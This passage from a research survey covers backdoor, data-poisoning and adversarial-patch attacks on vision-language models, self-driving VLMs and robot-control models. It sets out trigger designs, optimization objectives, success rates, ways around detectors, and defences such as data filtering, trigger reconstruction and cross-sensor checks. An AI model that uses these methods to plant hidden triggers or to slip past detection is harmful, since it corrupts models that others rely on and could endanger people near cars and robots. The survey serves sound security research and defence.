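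The researchers then added examples that contained only one part of the trigger and had normal answers. For VL-Trojan on LLaVA, the text alone then worked in 9.3 percent of cases and the full trigger in 98.8 percent. But the simplest two-part attack still depended mostly on its text. The text alone worked in 79.1 percent of cases, and the text with the patch worked in 81.7 percent. An attacker who wants only the full trigger to work therefore has to supply extra examples, and even these don't always help.

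The attack's success also depends on which parts of the model the developer trains. With the small patch and 5 percent poisoned data, training only LLaVA's vision encoder produced replaced perception in 85.6 percent of cases, compared with 45.7 percent when only the language model was trained. For swapped concepts, the rates were 41.4 percent with the vision encoder and 64.0 percent with the language model. This may be because replacing a whole picture mostly requires changing its vectors, while replacing one word in an answer depends more on the language model.

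### When the attacker runs the training

Some attackers fine-tune a public model themselves and publish the result for others to download. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two such attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, which need none of the original developer's training data. Both make a model insert the attacker's text into its answers when it receives a picture containing the trigger. TrojVLM adds a loss term that keeps the rest of the answer relevant to the picture, and VLOOD adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training.

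BadToken, another attack of this kind, also keeps the image vectors close to those of a clean copy of the model. *BackdoorVLM* found little benefit from this addition. BadToken made the model refuse in 99.9 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. The BadToken model also scored lower on ordinary questions about pictures (65.6 versus 72.4).

The comparison may be unfair to specialized attacks because every attack had to use the same simple patch. BadVision normally relies on optimized noise, and with the patch it replaced the model's perception in only 52.7 percent of cases. Still, an attacker who can place enough examples in the training data seems to lose little by not controlling the training itself.

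### A backdoored model that looks safer

Surprisingly, in the jailbreak tests, the LLaVA models with a text backdoor were much safer than the original LLaVA when the request had no trigger. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model carried out.

| Model | LLaVA, no trigger | LLaVA, trigger | Qwen, no trigger | Qwen, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.6 | – | 7.5 | – |
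| One-word backdoor | 0.0 | 99.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Blended-image backdoor | 0.0 | 95.4 | 5.6 | 69.0 |
| Small-patch backdoor | 26.1 | 32.3 | 15.4 | 37.2 |

The training data explains this. For each harmful instruction with the trigger and a compliant answer, the researchers added a similar one without the trigger and with a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present. The refusals also worked as ordinary safety training, which the original LLaVA had evidently lacked.

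The backdoored model would therefore look like an improvement in an ordinary safety test, which doesn't include the trigger. A real attacker has good reason to add such refusals because they hide the backdoor and would look legitimate to anyone who read the data.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. A model that can't reliably detect the patch is trained to comply with some requests and refuse others that it can barely distinguish from them. It then complies some of the time, with or without the patch. On Qwen, this failed backdoor doubled the rate of harmful answers to requests with no trigger, so a routine safety test might detect it but miss the backdoor that worked.

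The benchmark's exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers judged whether a jailbreak had succeeded by how the answer opened, and the models had learned those openings from the poisoned data, so a rate of 99.7 percent doesn't show that the answers contained useful harmful content. They also compared each backdoored model with the same model before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on only the clean examples would have been a better control, and one fine-tuned on both the clean examples and the added refusals would have shown how much of the improvement came from the refusals.

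The same problem affects the test for side effects. LLaVA's score on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 76.7 to about 75.2, and Qwen's fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. Nearly all the poisoned models lost about the same amount, so the fine-tuning probably caused the drop, not the poison. Either way, a developer who saw a drop of a point and a half after fine-tuning would be unlikely to suspect an attack.

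### Poisoning without an added trigger

An attacker doesn't always need a trigger. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a VLM misdescribe every ordinary picture of a chosen subject, such as one politician, so users would receive false answers without doing anything unusual.

Carlini and Terzis had paired pictures with wrong captions, which a person can spot. In Shadowcast, each picture appears to match its text. To make the model mistake subject A for subject B, the attacker takes a photograph of B with a correct description and alters it slightly so that the vision encoder gives it nearly the same vector as a photograph of A:

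$$\min_{x_p}\; \|F(x_p) - F(x_A)\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x_p - x_B\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$F$ is the encoder, $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two photographs, and $x_p$ is the poisoned picture. Xu and colleagues set the budget $\epsilon$ at 8 of 255 levels. Someone checking the data sees B with a matching description, but the language model receives a vector representing A with the description of B and learns to associate the two. The poisoned picture is an adversarial example, like those Jia and colleagues use against commercial models, but it harms the model during training.

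In the researchers' own tests on LLaVA-1.5, more than 50 poisoned examples (a poisoning rate of 1.4 percent) caused the model to name the wrong politician in over 95 percent of new pictures and to mistake one dashboard warning light for another in over 80 percent. With 30 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

Other versions of the attack taught the model to praise junk food as healthy or to describe children playing video games as good for their physical health. GPT-3.5 judged whether these answers fit the attacker's message, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in 99 percent of cases. The video-game result should be read with caution because a model trained on clean data already gave such answers for about half of the pictures.

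The attack also worked, although less well, when the researchers computed the pictures on a different VLM, and it survived JPEG compression in three of the four tasks.

In *BackdoorVLM*, the same attack scored 0 percent on both LLaVA and Qwen. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | *BackdoorVLM* |
|---|---|---|
| False identification | One politician as another, one warning light as another | A car as a banana |
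| Clean examples | 3,500 image descriptions | 20,000 captions, questions and dialogues |
| Poisoned share | Strong from 1.4% | About 1% |
| Training of the language model | Small added matrices (LoRA), one pass | All weights, two passes |
| Success on LLaVA-1.5 | Over 95% and over 80% | 0% |

The benchmark's researchers blame the choice of concepts, since the attack's inventors had used pairs that resemble each other. This is plausible because images of two politicians in suits probably have similar vectors, so a faint change can bring one close to the other, while making a banana resemble a car would take a much larger change. But the researchers didn't test a related pair in their own setup, so they haven't isolated the cause.

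The clean data might explain the gap. Cars are among the most common objects in everyday photographs, so the benchmark's 20,000 examples probably contained many correctly described cars, each of which counteracts the poisoned examples. A small set of image descriptions is unlikely to contain many pictures of one particular warning light. The poisoned share doesn't explain the gap, because 30 poisoned examples among 3,500 is also below 1 percent and had a large effect.

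The benchmark also includes extra examples of cars with correct answers, so that the other attacks swap the concept only when their trigger is present. If the researchers included these examples when testing Shadowcast too, the training directly countered the attack, which relies on the model getting ordinary cars wrong. Running the warning-light attack on the benchmark's data would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, the zero result is better evidence that the attack doesn't extend to unrelated concepts in varied data than that it doesn't work.

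Xu and colleagues didn't test any defences. A CLIP filter like the one LAION's maintainers used might detect the poisoned pictures, because each picture's vector represents one concept while its text describes another, a mismatch that a person can't see. The filter would probably work best with an encoder similar to the attacker's.

### Triggers made of meaning

BadSem, an attack by Zhong and colleagues, uses a contradiction between the picture and the question as its trigger. For example, the model outputs a fixed word when the user asks about a red curtain and the curtain in the picture is white. If the user asks about a red bus and the bus is red, the model answers normally. Neither the picture nor the question is suspicious alone, so a defender has no patch or odd word to find.

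The researchers built the poisoned data by changing a colour or an object in either the question or the picture. They kept only the question-picture pairs that at least two of three VLMs labelled contradictory. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision.

With 5 percent poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of cases when the contradiction came from the question and in 91 to 99 percent when it came from the picture. These figures are generous because the researchers tried several contradictions for each test picture and counted a success if any of them triggered the backdoor.

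The models seem to have learned something narrower than contradiction in general. Backdoors trained on wrong colours rarely responded to wrong objects, and vice versa, with success rates between 1 and 21 percent. Some backdoors also went off by mistake. With 2 percent of the data poisoned, LLaVA gave the attacker's word in up to 6.8 percent of answers to questions that mentioned a colour correctly, which a user would soon notice. Adding correctly matched examples to the poisoned data cut such errors on LLaVA from over 4 percent to under 0.5 percent, with little loss in the attack's success rate.

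An honest user can unknowingly set off this trigger by misremembering a colour or mistaking one animal for another. The attacker therefore doesn't have to be present, but also doesn't control when the backdoor activates.

*Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor triggered by the subject of the conversation. When the model's answer concerns a chosen object, the model includes a promotional message. The backdoor works on users' own photographs and questions, with nothing added to the input. Shadowcast also affects every ordinary picture of its subject, but in this attack the answer can be correct apart from the advertisement.

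Two more papers look for triggers and effects that are harder to notice. *FreqDoor* (2026) hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make up the picture, and applies it to captioning and question answering. *Phantasia* (2026) studies backdoors whose output adapts to the context. Earlier attacks mostly produced a fixed phrase that a simple text search could find.

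### A backdoor that leaves the model unchanged

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, produced behaviour that looks like a backdoor without touching the training data or the weights. Their attack, AnyDoor, adds one optimized pattern to every image the model receives. The model then answers normally unless the user's question contains a trigger word, in which case it gives the attacker's output. The objective has a term for each condition:

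$$\min_{A}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[w_1\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(A(V_k),\,T(Q_k)),\,y^*\big) + w_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(A(V_k),\,Q_k),\,M(V_k,Q_k)\big)\Big]$$

$A$ adds the pattern to image $V_k$, $T$ adds the trigger word to question $Q_k$, and $y^*$ is the attacker's output. The first term makes that output likely when both the pattern and the word are present. The second keeps the answer close to the model's usual answer when only the pattern is present. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance the two terms.

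A patterned frame six pixels wide, optimized on 40 pairs of pictures and questions, made LLaVA-1.5 produce exactly the attacker's chosen output in 89.5 to 95.5 percent of cases across three datasets. A faint pattern over the whole image, with pixel changes capped at 32 levels, did so in 52.5 to 72.5 percent of cases. Forcing the model to output a command to delete a user's account worked in 46.5 percent of cases, less often than forcing a plain sentence.

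Without the trigger word, the answers scored 61 to 76 out of 100 for overlap with the model's original wording, so the frame changed many ordinary answers at least a little. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the attack's success rate fell from 89.5 to 74.0 percent on photographs and from 95.5 to 45.5 percent on computer-generated pictures.

Lu and colleagues imagine an attacker who sticks the pattern onto a robot's camera, covering its whole view, and later speaks the trigger word. They tested the attack only on digital images and video frames. They point out that images give an attacker much more room for manipulation, while words are easier to supply at the right moment, so it makes sense to prepare the attack with an image and trigger it with a word.

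AnyDoor is a conditional adversarial example. Its formula is a special case of the one Bailey and colleagues used for image hijacks, which lets the attacker choose a different answer for each user text $c$. In AnyDoor, the target answer is the harmful output if $c$ contains the trigger word and the normal answer if it doesn't, and the formula also averages over many pictures. Like the image hijacks, AnyDoor is a white-box attack.

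An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model has a backdoor. Two robots might respond to the same word in the same way, one because of its weights and the other because of a sticker on its camera. Scanning the second robot's weights would find nothing, and removing the sticker would fix it, but the first robot needs new weights. An attacker who uses AnyDoor can also switch to a new trigger word by computing a new pattern, while a planted backdoor stays the same until someone retrains the model.

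### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Defenders can look for poisoned examples before the final training, check the finished model for signs of a backdoor, or try to train the backdoor away. The first option is the most attractive because, if it works, the model never learns the backdoor.

Several methods rely on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Lyu found that in backdoored text models, trigger words draw attention away from the words that matter. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) applies a similar idea to VLMs. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over each training example, since a trigger tends to concentrate attention in one place. It then selects the layers in which the examples separate into two groups and removes the group with unusually concentrated attention.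 The defender needs no clean reference data.

This should work best for small patches. In the attention maps in *BackdoorVLM*, attention was sharply concentrated on a patch but spread out for the blended image, which was also the more effective trigger. It may work even less well for a contradiction between picture and question, because the contradiction has no single location. Zhong and colleagues found that their backdoored model paid more attention to the real object in the picture, such as a cat when the question mentioned a dog, as a careful reader would.

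Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, argue that existing filters don't generalize well across types of trigger. They measure how the model divides its attention between the system's instructions, the image and the user's question. In their experiments, poisoned examples disturbed this balance whatever the trigger looked like. The method finds the parts of the attention mechanism that respond most clearly and combines their votes to decide which examples to remove. They report consistently strong results across several models and attacks. An attacker who knows the method could look for poisoned examples that keep the balance normal.

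### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model has no training data to filter, but it can try trigger reconstruction, which DECREE uses on encoders. It searches for a small change that makes many different inputs produce the same result. If the search succeeds, the company also learns roughly what the trigger looks like.

The method works fairly well on CLIP-like models. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that its detector found 91.7 percent of backdoored CLIP models in a test where both the trigger and the target were text, and that 87.3 percent of the models it flagged had a backdoor. A scan took about six minutes. The researchers suspect that reconstruction is harder on SigLIP, a similar model, because its training may spread the vectors more widely.

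These rates come from attacks that were not specifically designed to evade detection. Liu and Zhang designed BadVision to evade DECREE, and a similar attack might evade this detector too.

A complete VLM is a much harder case because its answers are free text. With a classifier, the defender can try each possible label in turn and search for a trigger that produces it. A VLM's backdoor might produce any sentence, so the defender has to guess the output as well as the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which reconstructs triggers in text-only language models, assumes that the model picks its answer from a fixed list of single tokens. It describes unrestricted generation as the most challenging version of the problem and leaves it to future work.

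*EntropyScan* (2026) tries to avoid the search by judging whether a whole VLM has a backdoor from how widely it spreads its attention over images. The defender could then avoid guessing the output. However, a text trigger might leave that attention unchanged, and text triggers were the most reliable in the benchmark.

### Training the backdoor away

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model again on clean data. Zhong and colleagues did this with 500 clean examples after planting BadSem, but the attack still succeeded in 81 to 100 percent of cases. In most tests, the success rate fell by only a few points or not at all. They also tried adding a written instruction not to answer misleading or unsafe questions, but the success rate stayed between 93 and 100 percent and often rose slightly.

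Clean data's small effect is unsurprising, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger and so the loss never penalizes the triggered answer. Training on them may still weaken the backdoor as the weights change, but only by accident. More data and longer training might work better, as further clean training slowly did in one of the text-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, but they also take more compute and can damage other abilities.

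Removing a backdoor is much easier if the defender knows the trigger, because they can then train the model to give normal answers to inputs that contain it. Reconstructing the trigger therefore helps with removal as well as detection. If the trigger remains unknown, the safest option is probably to return to an earlier copy of the model and fine-tune it again on data the developer trusts.

The models tested in *BackdoorVLM* and by Zhong and colleagues are all open and have between 2 and 11 billion parameters. These tests don't show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor in the largest commercial models, whose developers use far more fine-tuning data and several more training stages.

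### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no detector can catch every possible backdoor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer. They give two ways to build such a backdoor, each of which hides it from a different kind of inspection.

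The first construction uses a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the public key can check. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that reads part of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A customer who can only submit inputs will never find one that exposes the difference, because that would require forging a signature. This works for any classifier, assuming only that secure signatures exist. But a customer who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

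The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data, though it applies only to simple kinds of model. In one of them, the model passes the input $x$ through many random waves and learns how to weigh the results:

$$\phi_w(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle w, x\rangle + b)\big)$$

An honest company draws each $w$ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret direction $s$, draws each $w$ so that $\langle w, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half, and does the rest of the training honestly. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts every wave by about half a period, so $\phi_w(x+s) \approx -\phi_w(x)$. All the results change sign, which flips the classification.

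To detect this, the customer would have to distinguish the attacker's draws from ordinary random ones without knowing $s$. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve this problem, called continuous learning with errors. Its difficulty depends on the same kind of lattice problems that cryptographers use to protect data against quantum computers. The researchers give a similar construction for neural networks with a single hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

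The construction also connects backdoors with adversarial examples. The small change $s$ flips the classification of any input, so every input has an adversarial example, but only the attacker knows how to exploit this. Nobody else can distinguish the model from one trained honestly, even one that resists small changes. Therefore, no efficient test of the finished model can certify that it is robust if the company that trained it might be dishonest.

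The theorem doesn't imply that the attacks on VLMs are undetectable. It applies to classifiers, and its strongest version covers only shallow models with random components. It also assumes an attacker who controls the training, including the random numbers, while someone who adds 200 examples to a dataset controls neither. Data poisoning also leaves traces unrelated to cryptography, such as the concentrated attention that some filters check for.

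But the theorem does show that testing alone, however thorough, can't in general assure a customer that a finished model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build backdoors that survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning the model on clean data wouldn't guarantee their removal. They suggest neutralizing a possible backdoor without detecting it, for example by adding random noise to each input many times and combining the answers. This can work when the trigger is a small change to the input, as $s$ is, but an unusual word in a question is not that kind of change.

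## Attacks on driving models and robots

A backdoored VLM can cause physical harm if its answers control a machine. In some experimental self-driving systems, a VLM receives the camera image and answers a question about what the car should do, and conventional planning software turns the answer into steering, braking and acceleration. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates BadVLMDriver, an attack that plants a backdoor in such a model and uses an everyday object as the trigger. When the object is in view, the model recommends sudden braking or acceleration. The paper assumes that the attacker is the company that supplies the VLM and therefore controls its training.

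### Pairing an object with an action

The attacker needs many road pictures that contain the object, and photographing them would be slow. Ni and colleagues instead had an image-editing model add the object to 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They asked the clean VLM for a safe action in each edited scene, then had a text model rewrite the answer so that it recommended the dangerous action but otherwise still fitted the picture.

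Each poisoned example had a clean twin with the original picture and the VLM's own answer to it. Training used both, with a weighted loss like the one in *BackdoorVLM*. Since the two pictures in a pair differ mainly in the object, the model learns to rely on the object to choose between the answers. Without the twins, LLaVA-1.5 recommended the dangerous action for 96 to 100 percent of ordinary pictures. When the twins were kept but one fixed sentence replaced the rewritten answers, it still did so for 35 to 83 percent.

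The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on another 1,000 nuScenes images, again adding the objects with the editing model. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA's answers that recommended the attacker's action.

| Object | Braking, object present | Braking, object absent | Accelerating, object present | Accelerating, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3 | 3.7 | 87.6 | 1.6 |
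| Balloon | 80.4 | 0.3 | 89.5 | 1.1 |
| Football | 70.5 | 1.1 | 65.2 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 67.6 | 1.9 | 70.1 | 1.8 |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3 | 0.9 | 57.8 | 2.1 |

MiniGPT-4 gave the dangerous answer in 57 to 79 percent of cases when the object was present and in at most 3.5 percent when it was absent. On standard visual question-answering tests, the backdoored LLaVA models scored within half a point of the clean model.

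Edited pictures might contain traces of the editing, so the researchers also used photographs of real objects. LLaVA recommended sudden acceleration for 92 percent of 100 photographs of people holding a red balloon. The researchers used only 25 photographs each for the cone and the football. One of the reported rates for these objects is 65 percent, which isn't a whole number of photographs out of 25, so those results are approximate at best.

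In every test, Ni and colleagues gave the model a still picture and judged the text of its answer. They report no test in which the model drove a vehicle, on a road or in a simulator. The experiment therefore shows that a real object can trigger dangerous advice, but not that a car would act on it.

The false activations would also matter more in a moving car. The paper's headline gives a rate of 0.3 percent for the balloon and acceleration, but its main table gives 1.1 percent. If the model made a decision every second and the errors were spread evenly, 1.1 percent would mean an unprovoked recommendation to accelerate about every minute and a half, which test drivers would probably notice.

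The backdoor was also fairly easy to remove. Further training on 3,000 ordinary images from the cars' rear cameras brought the football trigger's success rate close to zero, whereas the 500 clean examples that Zhong and colleagues used had little effect on BadSem. Ni and colleagues consider retraining on 3,000 images infeasible for companies that buy a finished VLM, but that seems too pessimistic for a company that develops self-driving cars, which could easily collect that many.

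Later papers report attacks with fewer false activations or attacks on a different part of the system. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and cross-lingual triggers, and reports an average success rate of 90 percent with no false activations on DriveVLM-Large, a model built for driving. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisons a world model, which predicts the next few seconds of video so that the car can plan its path. The poisoned clips show a rider in yellow who is missing from the later frames. When the trained model sees such a rider, it predicts a clear road, and the planned path doesn't avoid the rider. The researchers tested one open-source system with front-camera clips, and they don't claim that the result extends to cars with several kinds of sensor or to planners that react as they drive.

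### Changing "stop" to "go"

An attacker with no influence over the training can try to alter the scene instead. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows how little this takes when the attacker has the weights. The target is PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM for general use. It receives a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go, and correctly answers "stop". The attacker changes the pixels to minimize the difference between two scores:

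$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = z_{stop}(x+\delta) - z_{go}(x+\delta)$$

Each $z$ is the model's raw score for a word, and the model always picks the word with the highest score. After four steps of projected gradient descent, "stop" was still 3.7 times as likely as "go". By the eighth step, "go" was the more likely word, and after 20 steps it was more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop".

The same method made the model answer "eject", a word the designers of a driving system might never have considered. Software that accepts only "stop" and "go" would reject that answer but would still accept a false "go".

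This version of the attack changes the whole image, which would require access to the car's camera feed. Someone at the roadside can only change part of the scene, for example with a sticker. NVIDIA also optimized a patch for this purpose but found it too brittle to work as a real sticker, because it has to cover exactly the right pixels.

### Optimizing over many views

A printed pattern looks different to the camera from the image on the attacker's computer. At a distance it covers fewer pixels and its fine detail blurs together, and from the side it appears skewed. Shadows and headlights change its colours, and the printer can't reproduce all of them in the first place. Attackers deal with this by optimizing the pattern over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

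$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x,p))\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch placed in scene $x$, $f$ is the model, and $t$ is a random change such as a rotation, a shift or a different brightness. The average favours patterns that work in most views over those that work perfectly in one. A patch also has an advantage over the faint changes in earlier sections because the attacker can use any colours inside its borders.

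*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers a vehicle's entire surface with a camouflage pattern, so that part of the pattern faces the camera from any angle. According to the paper, earlier attacks weaken when lighting, scale and perspective change. *PhysPatch* (2025) optimizes a patch's shape and location along with its content. Its tests used only the first frame from each of 1,000 driving scenes, and they targeted general VLMs rather than models built for driving. A real car receives many frames as it approaches a patch, so the patch would have to keep working long enough to affect the driving.

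### Patches that disrupt a robot arm

The evidence from robot arms is better because researchers can run whole tasks thousands of times in a simulator. The attacks target vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical arm takes seven numbers at each step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

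Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA, an open model that divides each movement's range into 256 small steps and picks one. An attack that merely makes it pick the wrong step may do nothing, since neighbouring steps differ by a tiny amount. The researchers therefore pushed each movement towards the far end of its range:

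$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{b} p^i_b(x+\delta)\, b \;-\; y^i_{far}\Big)^2$$

The inner sum averages the possible values $b$ of movement $i$, weighted by the probability $p^i_b$ the model gives each one. The target $y^i_{far}$ is whichever end of the range is further from the correct movement. During the optimization, the researchers randomly rotated and sheared the images to prepare the patch for real camera views.

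They tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks, running each task 50 times. OpenVLA failed 23.5 percent of the time without a patch and 28.3 percent with a patch of random noise. With the optimized patch, it failed every time. A patch computed on images from real robots also caused failure every time in the simulator.

A simpler objective, which only lowered the probability of the correct step, did almost as well as the special objective when the patch came from simulated images. The special objective's advantage was larger when the patch came from real images. When both attacks targeted a single movement, the patch made with the simpler objective caused the model to fail 60.8 percent of one group of tasks, compared with 98.8 percent for the patch made with the special objective.

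Wang and colleagues then tried the patch on a real UR10e arm with a fixed webcam. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, they report an attack success rate of just over 43 percent. They don't report in the main text how often the arm failed without the patch, so the patch may not have caused all of those failures. Still, the drop from 100 percent in simulation roughly indicates how much a simulator can overstate an attack's success.

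In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether one patch could work on models that the attacker had never seen. They used a model called FastWAM to compute a 25-centimetre square that would push the model's internal vectors as far as possible from their normal values at the stage just before they become movements. They then placed the square under the object the robot had to handle. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks that four other models completed, for one of the two versions of the patch.

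| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

This attack transferred much better than the jailbreak images Schaeffer and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that the goal is easier, since almost any wrong movement can ruin a task. All the models also worked in the same simulated scenes, so they may have learned to rely on similar visual cues.

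The same patch was much less effective elsewhere on the table, where the four models still completed 51 to 91 percent of their tasks. When the researchers put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robot usually handled the first correctly before failing. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the patch. Liu and colleagues say that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but they give no success rates for it in their main text.

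### Wrong movements change the next picture

Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer about a picture, a robot's wrong movement changes the next image its model receives. If the arm drifts a few centimetres, the camera shows a position that was rarer in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. This helps an attacker who only wants the task to fail.

The same feedback is an obstacle for an attacker who wants the robot to carry out a different task. The attacker might record the robot doing that task and optimize a pattern to make it reproduce the recorded movements. During the attack, however, small errors lead the arm to positions that aren't in the recording, and the recorded movements are wrong for those positions.

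Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, deal with this by repeatedly running the robot with the current pattern and collecting the images $o_i$ from the positions it actually reaches. They then ask the same model what it would do from there if it had received the attacker's instruction. In simplified form, the objective is:

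$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_i D\big(\pi(o_i+\delta,\, c_{user}),\; \pi(o_i,\, c_{attacker})\big)$$

The model $\pi$ turns an image and an instruction $c$ into a movement, and $D$ measures the difference between two movements. The attack focuses on the point where the robot stops making progress and preserves the earlier movements that got it there. Ye and colleagues report that this improved redirection in simulation and also worked on a real robot. The attack requires the model's weights and a separate pattern for each pair of tasks.

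### Backdoors in robot models

*BadVLA* (2025) plants a backdoor that makes a robot fail when a trigger such as a red mug is in view. The attacker controls the training and proceeds in two stages. The first changes only the part of the model that processes images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{ref}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i')-f_\theta(x_i)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

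The first term keeps the vectors of clean images $x_i$ close to those of the original model $f_{ref}$. The second pushes the vectors of the same images with the trigger, $x_i'$, far away from them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest on clean data. Because the rest of the model never learns to handle the displaced vectors, its movements become erratic when they appear. This attack only needs to move the vectors far away, whereas BadVision, the encoder attack described earlier, moves those of triggered images towards a chosen target.

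The researchers tested backdoored versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO with three triggers: a block of pixels, a mug and a stick. The models completed 93 to 100 percent of the tasks without the trigger and 0 to 5 percent with it. The original models still completed at least 93 percent with the same objects in view, so the objects alone did not cause the failures. On SpatialVLA, another robot model, success in a second simulator fell from 70 percent to zero on three tasks, though these round figures probably come from few trials.

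The arm usually started normally, then drifted off course and missed the object. Heavy JPEG compression and added noise barely weakened the backdoor, and it mostly survived further training on clean data from other groups of tasks.

*BadVLA* also compares its method with ordinary data poisoning, which produced a model that failed every task with or without the trigger. This result is weak evidence about poisoning in general, because poisoned models in later experiments still performed their normal tasks well. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier poisoning methods on four robot models in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. When 1 percent of the demonstrations were poisoned, the models still completed between 68 and 91 percent of their normal tasks on average.

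Those earlier methods try to make the robot complete a whole task of the attacker's choosing when the trigger is in view, such as moving a cup when the user asked for a bowl, which is harder than making it fail. The methods succeeded in only 8 to 18 percent of cases on average. Huang and colleagues reached 78.2 percent with the same share of poisoned demonstrations, while success on normal tasks fell by only three to four percentage points. They first optimized the trigger object's texture, size and position, then trained separate sets of added weights on the clean and the poisoned demonstrations so that the many clean examples wouldn't drown out the few poisoned ones.

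This attack depends on how the developer trains on the poisoned demonstrations, which an outsider who slips a few into a public dataset can't control. The 1 percent figure therefore makes the attack sound more accessible than it is. For an outsider, the older methods' figure of 8 to 18 percent is probably the better guide. The researchers also report successful trials on a real robot.

A trigger in the real world has to work despite changes in light and angle, as a patch does, though an ordinary object is easier to recognize than a fine pattern. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses everyday objects in a particular state, such as an upturned cup or an open drawer, and demonstrates the attack both in simulation and on a real Franka arm. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger instead of camera input, and reports success rates above 90 percent across five models and five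 real-world tasks.

### From the simulator to a deployed machine

The simulator results show that these robot models don't recover from the attacks by themselves, even though they receive new images throughout the task. Tests on still images can't show this. The real-arm experiments suggest that it isn't just an artifact of simulation. But a laboratory arm usually has a fixed camera and a small set of tasks, and faces an attacker who knows the setup, so the attacks' success rates are poor estimates for a robot in a busy warehouse.

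The evidence about cars is weaker. The tests of BadVLMDriver and *PhysPatch* measured only a model's response to still images, and those of *BadDreamer* measured only a predicted path. These results are good reason not to let an unverified VLM control a car alone, but they don't establish a crash rate for any vehicle on the road, because a vehicle may have other sensors and software that can overrule the model.

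Separate sensors should help most against altered images. A patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera does not directly affect a radar or lidar measurement of the distance to that pedestrian. A robot's joint sensors can play a similar role. Some of Wang's patches look like the joints of a robot arm, and *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that such a patch produces strong robot-like features in the image encoder, as if a second robot were in view. The joint sensors measure where the robot's arm is, so a mismatch with the image can reveal the attack.

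Checking sensors against each other is less effective against a backdoor. The child with the balloon is really there, and the camera and radar agree about it, but the model's recommendation is wrong. In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is a true reading from the joint sensors, so comparing it with the image would reveal nothing.

A rule that limits actions can still stop the harm in such cases. If emergency braking takes priority whenever something is in the car's path, a recommendation to accelerate towards the child has no effect. Like permission limits for software agents, the rule works without detecting the attack, provided that the model can't switch it off. NVIDIA advises developers to consider the whole system, including safety controls outside the model.

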